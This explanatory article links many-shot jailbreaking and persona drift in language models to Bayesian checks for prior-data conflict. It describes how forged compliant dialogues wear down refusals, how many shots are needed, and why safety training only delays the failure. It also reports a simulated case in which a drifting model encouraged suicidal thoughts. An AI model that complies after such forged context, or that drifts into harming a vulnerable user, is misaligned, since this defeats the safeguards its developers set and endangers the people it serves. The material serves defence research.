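# Detecting when a prompt overrides a language model's trained behaviour

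## What does it mean for a prompt to override a model's training?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write their replies, a word or part of a word at a time. Companies train these models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon. But a model's reply also depends on everything earlier in the conversation, and enough of the right text can make the model behave in ways the company trained it not to.

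A prompt overrides a model's training when the model would answer a request in line with its training if the request stood alone, but answers differently after particular text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this change. A model answers a question with no earlier text, then debates, reads or does research for a while, and then answers the same question again. Apart from the randomness in any model's replies, a difference between the two answers must come from the added text, because nothing else has changed.

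### Training, and the text in front of the model

Training happens in two phases. In *pretraining*, a developer trains the model on books, news articles, computer code and web forums, adjusting its *weights* (the billions of numbers that determine how it computes) until it predicts the next piece of text well. Predicting a forum argument requires some understanding of the people arguing, so the model becomes able to continue text in the voices of many characters, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls personas. Even at this stage, a helpful assistant can be one of them. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues prompted a model with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

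In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the weights again on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. This produces trained dispositions, which are ways of behaving that training has made likely when the prompt does not push against them. Post-training makes some replies more probable and others less so; it does not install a rule that the program looks up before replying. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments on three open models that post-training steers a model towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully the idea of personas explains AI assistants.

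A model's *context* is the text it reads before it writes its next reply. It includes the user's latest message, the developer's standing instructions, any documents or search results, and all earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies. The *context window* is the most text the model can take into account at once. It is measured in *tokens*, the units in which a model processes text. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to a primer from the University of New Mexico. In 2020, the window of OpenAI's GPT-3 held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens for that 2026 model, roughly five hundred times as much. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* compares a million tokens to three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

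A model's weights don't change when it picks something up from the text in its context. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this *in-context learning* in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3. They gave the model a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern. It could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing the word defined once. Each worked example is a *shot*, so a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, and a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the shots or recognises a pattern from pretraining. The learning is lost when the conversation ends and the context is gone, unless some other program saves notes and pastes them into the next conversation.

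### A refusal that ends and a character that shifts

One blunt way to override a refusal is to fill the context with examples of compliance. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, had a model without safety training write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled these, formatted them as an invented conversation between a user and the target model, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently, with the effect growing quite regularly in between. The attack needs the kind of access that programmers have, because the ordinary chat websites did not let users insert a made-up history. It also needs a large context window, so it became practical only when windows grew.

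In the other case, there is no attacker, but over a long conversation the character a model shows can move away from the one its developer trained. Researchers usually call this persona drift, and it is in-context value drift when it involves the model's values or character. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues simulated, a user in emotional distress talked with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which gradually moved away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Milder shifts occur in everyday work. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of real programming sessions and, at various points, asked a model an unrelated question with the session so far as its context. After the real session, the model named Python as its favourite programming language, but after meaningless filler text of the same length it said it had no preferences. Ding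 and colleagues say they measure a change in how the model responds, without assuming that some inner self has changed.

### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

Statisticians have a standard way to work out how far evidence should change an opinion. For example, suppose one machine in 10,000 leaves a factory with a hidden fault. An inspector has a test that reads "fault" on 75% of faulty machines and 25% of sound ones. The inspector tests one machine ten times, the runs are independent, and the test reads "fault" every time. How likely is it that the machine is faulty?

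Before any test, the odds that the machine is faulty are 1 to 9,999. This is the *prior*, the belief before the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Each reading has probability 0.75 if the machine is faulty and 0.25 if it is sound, so each one favours the fault 3 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by these ratios. Ten factors of 3 make 59,049, which raises the odds of a fault to about 5.9 to 1, a probability of about 86%. This is the *posterior*, the belief after the data.

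Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, the form that Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, recommends for measuring the strength of evidence. The *log-odds* of a hypothesis H is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and for evidence e the rule reads:

$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\text{not }H\mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} + \ln\frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \text{not }H)}$$

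The inspector starts at −9.21. Each reading adds ln 3, or 1.10, and ten of them bring the total to 1.78, which is the logarithm of 5.9.

| "Fault" readings so far | Log-odds | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.21 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | −3.72 | 0.02 to 1 | 2.4% |
| 8 | −0.42 | 0.66 to 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.68 | 2.0 to 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.78 | 5.9 to 1 | 86% |

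Each reading adds the same amount to the log-odds that the machine is faulty, but the probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply. After five readings, the log-odds have covered 60% of the distance to even odds, yet the inspector would still be right to bet heavily that the machine is sound. Someone who saw only the inspector's bets would see no change until the eighth or ninth reading.

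One more quantity comes out of the same example. The inspector was a little lucky, because even a faulty machine passes a quarter of its tests, and each pass counts 3 to 1 the other way. On average a faulty machine yields 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10, or 0.55, per test. This average is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the readings a faulty machine gives from those a sound machine gives. In general, for two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

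$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the *nat*. The larger the divergence, the fewer observations it takes to tell P from Q. At 0.55 nats a test the inspector should expect to need about 17 tests to reach even odds. A swindler who showed only the "fault" readings would get there in nine.

KL divergence can also measure how much a belief has changed. When the inspector's probability that the item is faulty rises from a prior of 0.01% to a posterior of 86%, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 7.46 nats, while the divergence of the prior from the posterior is 1.93 nats. Because the measure is not symmetric, a KL figure means little unless its author says which distribution comes first in the formula.

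### The disposition as a prior

Now put a language model in the inspector's place. The hypothesis is that the assistant in this conversation is one that complies with harmful requests, and the alternative is that it refuses them. Training sets the prior odds, which for a well-trained model are very low. The context is the evidence, each shot of compliance being more probable if the assistant is a complier. The reply is a draw from the posterior. If the odds had reached 5.9 to 1, and each kind of assistant always acted true to type, then a hundred copies of the same prompt would bring about 86 compliant replies and 14 refusals. (A single refusal would therefore be weak evidence that the disposition had held.)

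This way of reading in-context learning goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt which says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". "Polish" is a good continuation, and so, in an ordinary biography, is "a physicist". The two earlier sentences settle the matter by making one hidden theme, or *concept*, much more probable than its rivals, namely that this is a text that pairs names with nationalities. To predict the next word, the model in effect averages over concepts:

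$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor is the posterior, which concentrates on the right concept as the number of examples grows. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the right concept is distinct enough from every other, meaning that the KL divergence between it and each other concept, summed over the tokens of one example, exceeds an error term. The error term arises because pretraining text rarely contains lists of unconnected examples.

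However, the proof covers an artificial case in which a simple random process with hidden states generates the pretraining text, the model fits that text perfectly, and there is no post-training. Extending the idea to a refusal that a company has trained in is a further step, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) takes explicitly. It writes the log-odds of a persona the model was trained against as prior log-odds plus evidence from the shots, much as in the factory example, except that each further shot adds less than the one before. Nobody supposes that a model calculates this sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, describes pretraining as teaching the model a shortcut from input to output that approximates what Bayes' rule would have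 given.

The analogy is only a model of how language models behave, and it could be wrong. It makes definite predictions, such as the slow start and sudden leap in the table, but experiments are needed to show whether real language models update this way. It also fits a many-shot jailbreak better than a long conversation with a distressed user. We can count the pieces of evidence in the jailbreak, but it is much less obvious what one piece of evidence is in the conversation, or how strongly it favours one character over another.

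### Why a large shift is not itself a fault

The arithmetic doesn't show whether an override is harmful or useful. If a shop pastes its new returns policy into the context, a model that kept quoting the old policy from its training data would be useless to the shop. A model may also need to override its training to follow a house style or an invented vocabulary. Bigelow and colleagues gave a model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped round, so that it had to ignore the labels' ordinary meaning and follow the examples. Its answers followed a curve similar to the one for harmful personas. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve for many-shot jailbreaks and for harmless tasks such as trivia questions. They warn that if one mechanism serves both, it may be hard to block the jailbreaks without making the model worse at the harmless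 tasks.

A single context can do both at once. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, long programming sessions shifted the models' manner but also made them more accurate at operating software tools when the same task continued. The researchers attributed this improvement to the task information still in the context. In ordinary chat, those sessions led models to ignore instructions about the format of their output.

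The many-shot jailbreak is a fault for two reasons other than the size of the shift. First, the evidence is forged. An attacker writes the same compliant answers whatever the assistant is really like, so a reader who knew where they came from would give each one a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, and even hundreds of them would add zero to the log-odds. Second, developers want some dispositions to stay fixed however good the evidence against them. In Bayesian terms, that requires prior odds of exactly zero, which no amount of data can move, but on this picture training supplies only a large but finite negative log-odds. A warning system that measured only the size of the shift would go off whenever somebody pasted in a glossary, so it would also need to consider which disposition had moved and who had written the text that moved it.

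## How do statisticians detect a clash between prior and data?

Statisticians also need to tell whether a posterior is far from the prior because the prior was vague and the data were precise, which is harmless, or because the prior was wrong. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) defines a *prior-data conflict* as a case where some values of the unknown quantity would explain the data well, but the prior gives those values little or no probability.

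Suppose the factory inspector now wants to know how many grams too high a set of scales reads. Errors in this factory's scales follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 grams and a standard deviation of 1 gram, so about 95% of them lie within 2 grams of zero. This distribution, written normal(0, 1), is the inspector's prior. The inspector puts a known weight on the scales several times, and the readings are on average 4 grams too high. This average has a standard error of 0.5 grams, which is roughly how far it would typically be from the true error.

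With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean that is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data mean. Each is weighted by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation (or standard error). The prior has precision 1 and the data have precision 4, so the posterior mean is (1 × 0 + 4 × 4) / 5, or 3.2 grams. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√5, or 0.45 grams.

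The estimate fits neither source well. An error of 3.2 grams would be extraordinary for this factory, and it is also 1.6 standard errors below the average reading. But the posterior's standard deviation would be 0.45 whether the readings averaged 4 grams or zero, so the inspector would report either estimate with the same confidence and would need a separate calculation to notice the problem.

### How surprising are the data?

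In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed comparing the data with the *prior predictive distribution*, the distribution of data one would expect if the prior were right. Statisticians can simulate it by drawing a value of the unknown quantity from the prior, generating data using that value, and repeating many times. If the real data look nothing like the simulated data, something in the model is wrong.

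Box's comparison tests the whole model at once, and Evans and Moshonov narrow it to the prior. They first use other methods to check the *sampling model*, the assumption about how the data arise for a given value of the unknown quantity. If that assumption fails, they see no point in testing the prior. Next they reduce the data to a *minimal sufficient statistic*, the smallest summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. This is the average reading for the scales and the number of heads for coin tosses. They prove that, given this summary, the remaining detail in the data has the same distribution under every prior, so it can't help detect a conflict.

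Write π(θ) for the prior on the unknown quantity θ, and T for the summary. The check is then

$$m(t)=\int p(t\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad p=P\big(m(T)\le m(t_{\text{obs}})\big)$$

where m is the prior predictive density and T on the right is a random draw from it. In words, p is the probability of getting a summary at least as improbable as the observed one, if the prior is right. For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and a data average ȳ with standard error s, this depends only on

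$$z=\frac{|\bar y-\mu_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+s^2}}$$

For the scales, z is 4/√1.25, or 3.58, and p is 0.00035. If the prior were right, the inspector would see readings this extreme about once in 2,900 sets of scales.

The s² in the formula allows for error in the data. If the standard error had been 4 grams, the same average of 4 would have given a z of 0.97, which is unremarkable. An estimate can lie far in the tails of the prior without conflicting with it if the data are too imprecise to rule out the values the prior favours.

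Evans and Moshonov also try the check on yes-or-no data. Their prior favours success rates around 20%, and they simulate ten trials. Nine successes give a p of 0.0001, and one success gives 0.74. With a flat prior, p is always 1, because every number of successes is equally probable.

However, the answer can depend on how the experimenter collected the data. Suppose someone tosses a coin until the first head appears, and 99 tails come first. With a flat prior, p is 0.01. Someone who had planned exactly 100 tosses and got one head would reach the same posterior, but with a p of 1. Evans and Moshonov attribute this to the prior. Tossing until a head appears presupposes that heads are possible, so a flat prior over the whole range from 0 to 1 for the probability of heads isn't really sensible.

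### Is the change in belief larger than expected?

Another approach starts from the size of the shift. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, compute the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior and compare it with the divergences that simulated data would produce:

$$\mathrm{KL}(y)=\int \pi(\theta\mid y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(\theta\mid y)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta,\qquad p_{\mathrm{KL}}=P\big(\mathrm{KL}(Y)\ge \mathrm{KL}(y_{\text{obs}})\big)$$

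Here Y is a data set drawn from the prior predictive distribution. For the scales, the observed divergence is 5.5 nats, while the divergence would average 0.8 nats over simulated data. Nott and colleagues prove that in this normal case their check gives exactly the same p as Evans and Moshonov's, so p is again 0.00035.

Without the simulated data for comparison, the number of nats would be hard to interpret. Suppose the inspector had much more precise data, with a standard error of 0.05, and the average reading was 1 gram too high. That error is ordinary for this factory (p is 0.32), but the divergence is 3.0 nats, because precise data narrow the inspector's belief a great deal wherever the readings fall. With the original standard error of 0.5, the average reading would have to be 2.85 grams too high to produce 3.0 nats, and p would then be 0.01. An alarm set at a fixed number of nats would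 treat the ordinary error and the unusual one alike.

The two checks can disagree outside the normal case. With a flat prior on a success rate, Evans and Moshonov's check never finds a conflict. One version of the divergence check, which uses the largest rise in log-density instead of the average, finds one when nearly all the trials succeed or nearly all fail. A hundred successes in a hundred trials would give a p of 2/101, or about 0.02. Nott and colleagues concede that this looks strange for a flat prior. It probably happens because such one-sided results narrow the range of plausible rates more than an even split does, so belief changes more.

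Most models have many unknowns, and an overall divergence may say little about the one that matters. For a single quantity ψ that depends on θ, Nott and colleagues use the prior and posterior of ψ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}_\psi(y)=\int \pi(\psi\mid y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(\psi\mid y)}{\pi(\psi)}\,d\psi$$

They again compare the result with its distribution over simulated data.

They apply a layered form of this idea to data from the public inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which cover deaths after complex heart surgery on children at twelve English hospitals. Their model combines a common death rate with each hospital's own effect, and under the prior these effects are all draws from one normal distribution. They then check each hospital's effect separately for excess deaths. Bristol's p is 0.010. It falls to 0.002 when they leave Bristol out of the estimate of what is typical, because Bristol's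 own deaths would otherwise raise that estimate. The next lowest p on the same basis is Oxford's, at 0.12.

This check can take a lot of computation, because it requires a separate posterior for each simulated data set. Nott and colleagues use fast approximations to reduce the computation, and in one example they use a thousand simulated data sets.

The analyst can also check for a particular kind of mistake. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, place the prior in a larger family, such as one with adjustable tails. They then calculate how quickly the probability of the data would rise if the prior changed in that way, and compare this rate with its distribution over simulated data. In the scales example, letting the prior's variance change gives the same p again.

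### How much does the conclusion depend on the prior?

An analyst who finds a surprising data set may still want to know whether the prior has distorted the answer. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, test this by making the prior slightly stronger or weaker, doing the same separately to the likelihood, and measuring how far the posterior moves. They raise one of the two to a power α close to 1:

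$$\pi_\alpha(\theta\mid y)\propto \pi(\theta)^{\alpha}\,p(y\mid\theta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi_\alpha(\theta\mid y)\propto \pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\alpha}$$

A power above 1 strengthens that component and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, α = 2 doubles the precision. For the likelihood, α = 2 is like having seen every independent observation twice.

In the scales example, doubling the prior's strength moves the posterior mean from 3.2 to 16/6, or 2.67 grams, which is 1.2 posterior standard deviations towards zero. Doubling the likelihood's strength instead moves the mean to 32/9, or 3.56 grams, which is 0.8 standard deviations the other way. The posterior is a compromise between two conflicting sources, so a small change to either one shifts it.

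The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require fitting the model again. Analysts usually represent a posterior by a few thousand random draws, and Kallioinen and colleagues reweight those draws. To raise the prior π(θ) to the power α, they weight each draw by π(θ) raised to the power α − 1. Their R package, *priorsense*, changes α by about 1% in each direction and measures how far the posterior moves. It uses the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1, and converts the result into a rate per doubling of α.

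Kallioinen and colleagues treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles, or to the standard deviation changing by a factor of about 0.3. They leave analysts free to choose another threshold if smaller or larger changes matter in their application. The pattern of the two sensitivities suggests the cause:

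| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Present | The data dominate, and the prior hardly matters |
| Present | Present | Possible prior-data conflict |
| Present | Low or absent | The data are weak relative to the prior |
| Absent | Absent | Outside the method's scope; problems in fitting the model will probably reveal it |

Weak data need not contradict the prior. If a researcher believes that an event happens to about one person in 1,000 and then observes 100 people without seeing it, the data provide little evidence about the event's rate, so the prior largely determines the estimate.

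In a case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted people's body fat from thirteen simpler characteristics, such as age, weight and the circumference of various body parts. They gave each characteristic's coefficient a normal(0, 1) prior. The estimates all looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. No other coefficient had a prior sensitivity above 0.03. Strengthening the prior moved the wrist coefficient towards zero, and strengthening the likelihood moved it away, as with the scales.

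The cause was a mismatch of scale. Wrist circumference varies much less from person to person than abdomen circumference (the variances were 0.83 for wrists and 102.65 for abdomens), so one unit of wrist circumference can correspond to a larger difference in body fat than one unit of abdomen circumference. A prior that was weak for the abdomen coefficient therefore restricted the wrist coefficient. Rescaling each prior to the spread of its measurement changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86 and reduced its prior sensitivity to 0.00.

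The diagnoses are less reliable when the prior is strong and there are few data. In simulations with 25 observations, Kallioinen and colleagues moved the true coefficients steadily further from the values the prior favoured. Prior sensitivity kept rising, but likelihood sensitivity began to fall as the prior came to dominate the posterior. A severe conflict can therefore start to look like weak data. Power-scaling also tests only small changes of one kind, and can't simply shift the prior's location. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the prior is harmless.

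### What happens when data swamp the prior?

If the inspector takes a hundred times as many readings and the average is still 4 grams, the standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The table shows this case and others with the same prior and average.

| Standard error of the data | z | p | Posterior mean | Move when the prior's strength doubles, in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
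| 2 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 3.58 | 0.00035 | 3.20 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 3.92 | 0.00009 | 3.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.00006 | 3.99 | 0.20 |

As the data improve, surprise rises and then levels off just below a z of 4, because the scales are about four prior standard deviations from what the inspector expected. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) cites a general result of this kind. With enough data, the p-value of Evans and Moshonov's check settles at the prior probability of values no more plausible under the prior than the true one.

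Prior sensitivity, by contrast, is modest when the data are poor, peaks when the prior and the data have comparable weight, and then fades as the data improve. At a standard error of 0.05, doubling the prior's strength moves the posterior by only 0.2 standard deviations, below the shift of about 0.3 that corresponds to the priorsense threshold. Power-scaling would then indicate that the data dominate, even though the prior is as wrong as before.

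Both results are correct. The inspector was wrong about these scales, but the mistake now hardly affects the estimate. Evans and Moshonov accept that an analyst with enough data can ignore a conflict when drawing conclusions. Nott and colleagues add in the 2019 paper that the conflict is still worth detecting, because it may reveal a misunderstanding in how the analyst set up the model. For instance, these scales may have come from another factory, and then the old prior will mislead the inspector about the next set too. Timing also matters when such checks are used on a long prompt, because evidence keeps accumulating and a sensitivity check can stop flagging the conflict just as the override becomes complete.

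### What do statisticians do about a conflict?

When the prior and data clash, the first step is to find out why. Nott and colleagues give the example of a prior based on misreported results from an earlier experiment. Correcting the report and forming a new prior raises no difficulty, even though the new data prompted the correction. But often there is no such error, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the prior.

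One option is to use a weaker prior. If the inspector widens the prior's standard deviation from 1 gram to 3, z falls to 1.3 and the posterior mean rises to 3.89. But an analyst who picks the new prior after seeing the data can pick whichever one makes the conflict disappear. Michael Evans and Gun Ho Jang therefore proposed that the analyst fix a sequence of progressively weaker priors in advance. They define each prior by how much less often it would lead to a conflict than the original, for instance half as often. If a conflict appears, the analyst moves along the sequence until it goes away. The choice still depends on the data, but only through the number of steps.

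Another option is a prior with *heavy tails*, meaning one whose density falls slowly far from the centre. When the standard error is 0.5, the inspector's normal prior pulls the estimate a fifth of the way to zero however extreme the readings are, so an average of 4 gives an estimate of 3.2 and an average of 10 would give 8. A Cauchy prior whose middle half covers the same range has much heavier tails, and its pull weakens as the conflict grows. It would give an estimate of about 3.87 for an average of 4 and about 9.95 for an average of 10.

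Heavy tails can also favour the prior. If the inspector kept the normal prior but assumed that the average reading itself might contain a very large error, the posterior would stay close to the prior and the readings would have little effect. The choice of tails therefore determines in advance whether the prior or the data is discounted when they clash, and it should not be the prior when a developer wants to preserve a refusal.

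*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on this approach, including proofs that, as two sources move further apart, one of them eventually loses all influence on the posterior. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those analysts routinely use. Gagnon (2021) uses theory and numerical experiments to study how well heavy-tailed priors work in regression.

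One argument for heavy-tailed priors comes from work on clinical trials by Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi. They point out that prior information may be good about where a quantity lies and how widely it varies, but is very weak about the tails. The tails are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. Someone who chooses a normal prior for convenience makes a strong commitment about extreme values, probably without meaning to, and Fúquene and colleagues say such priors may be called "dogmatic".

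*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents an R package that combines several of these methods for clinical trials. In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration now asks companies to examine how their conclusions depend on the prior and on conflicts with it. The package compares prior and data before anyone fits a full model, and by default it reports a conflict when Box's p is below 0.05. It also gives four other figures, including the *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p and would be 11.5 bits for the scales. Penn cautions that the five figures are not independent evidence, since all of them depend on how far the data lie from the prior relative to their spreads. The paper does not measure how often the package would report a conflict when the prior is right.

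Penn's package can also build a *robust mixture* prior, which combines the original prior with a vague one. Suppose the inspector gives 80% of the weight to normal(0, 1) and 20% to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If the readings then average 4 grams with a standard error of 0.5, Bayes' rule raises the vague part's weight from 20% to 94% and gives an estimate of 3.94 grams. If the readings had agreed with the original prior, the vague part would have lost weight.

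Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting the prior until the software stops flagging a conflict. A prior fitted to the data no longer brings independent information, and the check can no longer reveal anything about it. They changed the body-fat priors because the wrist prior was more restrictive than anyone had intended. If it had expressed real knowledge about wrists, they say, changing it might have been wrong.

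Some priors are meant to clash with the data. In an invented cancer trial, Penn includes a sceptical prior centred on a response rate of 20%, to see whether the trial's result would persuade a doubter. When 18 of 40 patients respond, the package reports a mild conflict (p = 0.026). Penn keeps the prior because a doubter should find that result surprising.

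## What happens to refusals as examples pile up?

If a refusal behaves like the factory inspector's belief, examples of compliance should start to weaken it at once, even though the replies look the same for a long time. Anil and colleagues provided the founding evidence on this in their 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaks. They compared five models from 2023 (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B), so the success rates they report are out of date. The curve they found has held up better, and much of the later work on defences starts from it.

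### Measuring a refusal before it fails

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of behaviour. In one set of tests, the last question in the prompt asked for help with something harmful, such as weapons or disinformation. In another, the model answered yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the questions were harmless, but the examples showed an assistant insulting the person who asked.

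All three behaviours became more common as the number of shots grew. Prompts with 256 shots consistently got Claude 2.0 to comply with harmful requests, and the rate of harmful replies had still not levelled off in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions and the insults, the model adopted the demonstrated behaviour almost completely. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers to the personality questions. A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than the other techniques in that benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

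Counting harmful replies is a crude way to follow the change. If the probability of a harmful reply rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, someone who sampled a hundred replies before and after would probably see only refusals both times. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log probability that the model assigned to harmful replies written in advance. In this example, it falls from 11.5 to 6.9 nats, which shows the weakening while the sampled replies are still refusals. The measurement requires access to the model's probabilities, which wasn't available for Google's models, so the researchers had to leave them out.

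### The power law

On every task, the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply after n shots followed a *power law*:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n\text{ shots})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The *exponent* α describes how fast the model learns from the examples. C sets the curve's starting height, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never goes below. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line that falls with slope α, which is why Anil and colleagues call C the *intercept*. They use C to measure how unlikely the harmful reply is without any examples, although C is strictly the value at one shot, because the formula has no value at zero shots.

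C and α behave differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the harmful reply is a single word, K is zero, and the model starts with C = 10 and α = 0.5. A developer then either doubles C or halves α.

| Shots | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
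| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling C makes the model look far safer in a short test, because the probability of the harmful reply at one shot falls by a factor of more than 20,000. But an attacker can get back to any earlier success rate by using four times as many shots. Halving α doesn't change the probability at one shot, but it slows the later rise so much that the probability would reach 54% only after 65,536 shots. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect.

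Unlike the factory inspector's readings, each further shot counts for less than the one before. The Bayesian account by Bigelow and colleagues has the same pattern. The first three extra shots remove 5 nats, while going from 64 to 256 shots removes only about 0.6.

Real replies are longer than one word, so any exact wording is improbable, even from a model that would readily comply. In some of the tests by Anil and colleagues, the negative log-probability was around 500 nats. This figure can show a trend, but it doesn't translate directly into a success rate, so the researchers also needed counts of harmful replies.

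Harmless tasks also followed a power law, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaks use the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. To explain the power law, Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model built around *induction heads*, components that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. Two mechanisms of this kind produced power laws in the simplified model. The researchers left testing for either mechanism in a real chatbot to future work.

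### Training delayed the failure

The study's most important result is that safety training raised this curve's intercept but did not reduce its exponent. Anil and colleagues tracked C and α while a model went through the two usual kinds of post-training: *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce good replies, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own replies and the developer rewards the better ones. Both made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but additional examples still eroded the refusal about as fast as before.

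Training aimed at the attack itself also raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent. The researchers trained a model on harmless replies to prompts containing up to ten shots of bad behaviour, then tested it with up to 30 shots. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, using a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same result. Increasing the share of these prompts to as much as half of the training mix made no qualitative difference.

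After supervised training, adding more examples of harmless behaviour to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, apparently because the model had already learned to give one. But the same model could still pick up harmful behaviour from harmful examples in the prompt.

In Bayesian terms, raising C resembles lowering the prior odds of a compliant assistant without bringing them to zero. Anil and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. A high floor, K, would also limit harmful replies. With K at 3, for instance, a one-word harmful reply could never have a probability above 5%. But Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during training either.

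The protection from a higher intercept depends on the exponent α and the length of the context window. Anil and colleagues accept that it might be enough for a model with a limited window. But GPT-6 Astra's window is about fifteen times as long as the longest prompts in their tests on harmful requests. If α were 0.5, fifteen times as many shots would cancel out a nearly fourfold increase in C. A developer could offer a shorter window, but that would make the model less useful.

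Larger models had larger exponents (α). Anil and colleagues compared several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and the larger ones generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. In the invented example, raising α from just 0.5 to 0.6 would halve the number of shots needed for a 29% success rate, from 64 to 32. The researchers found this worrying because learning quickly from examples is also much of what makes a large model useful. However, the comparison covered one family from 2023, and later models differ in training as well as size.

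### A flatter curve on a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did change the slope. They confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, followed a power law before any intervention. Then they combined two defences.

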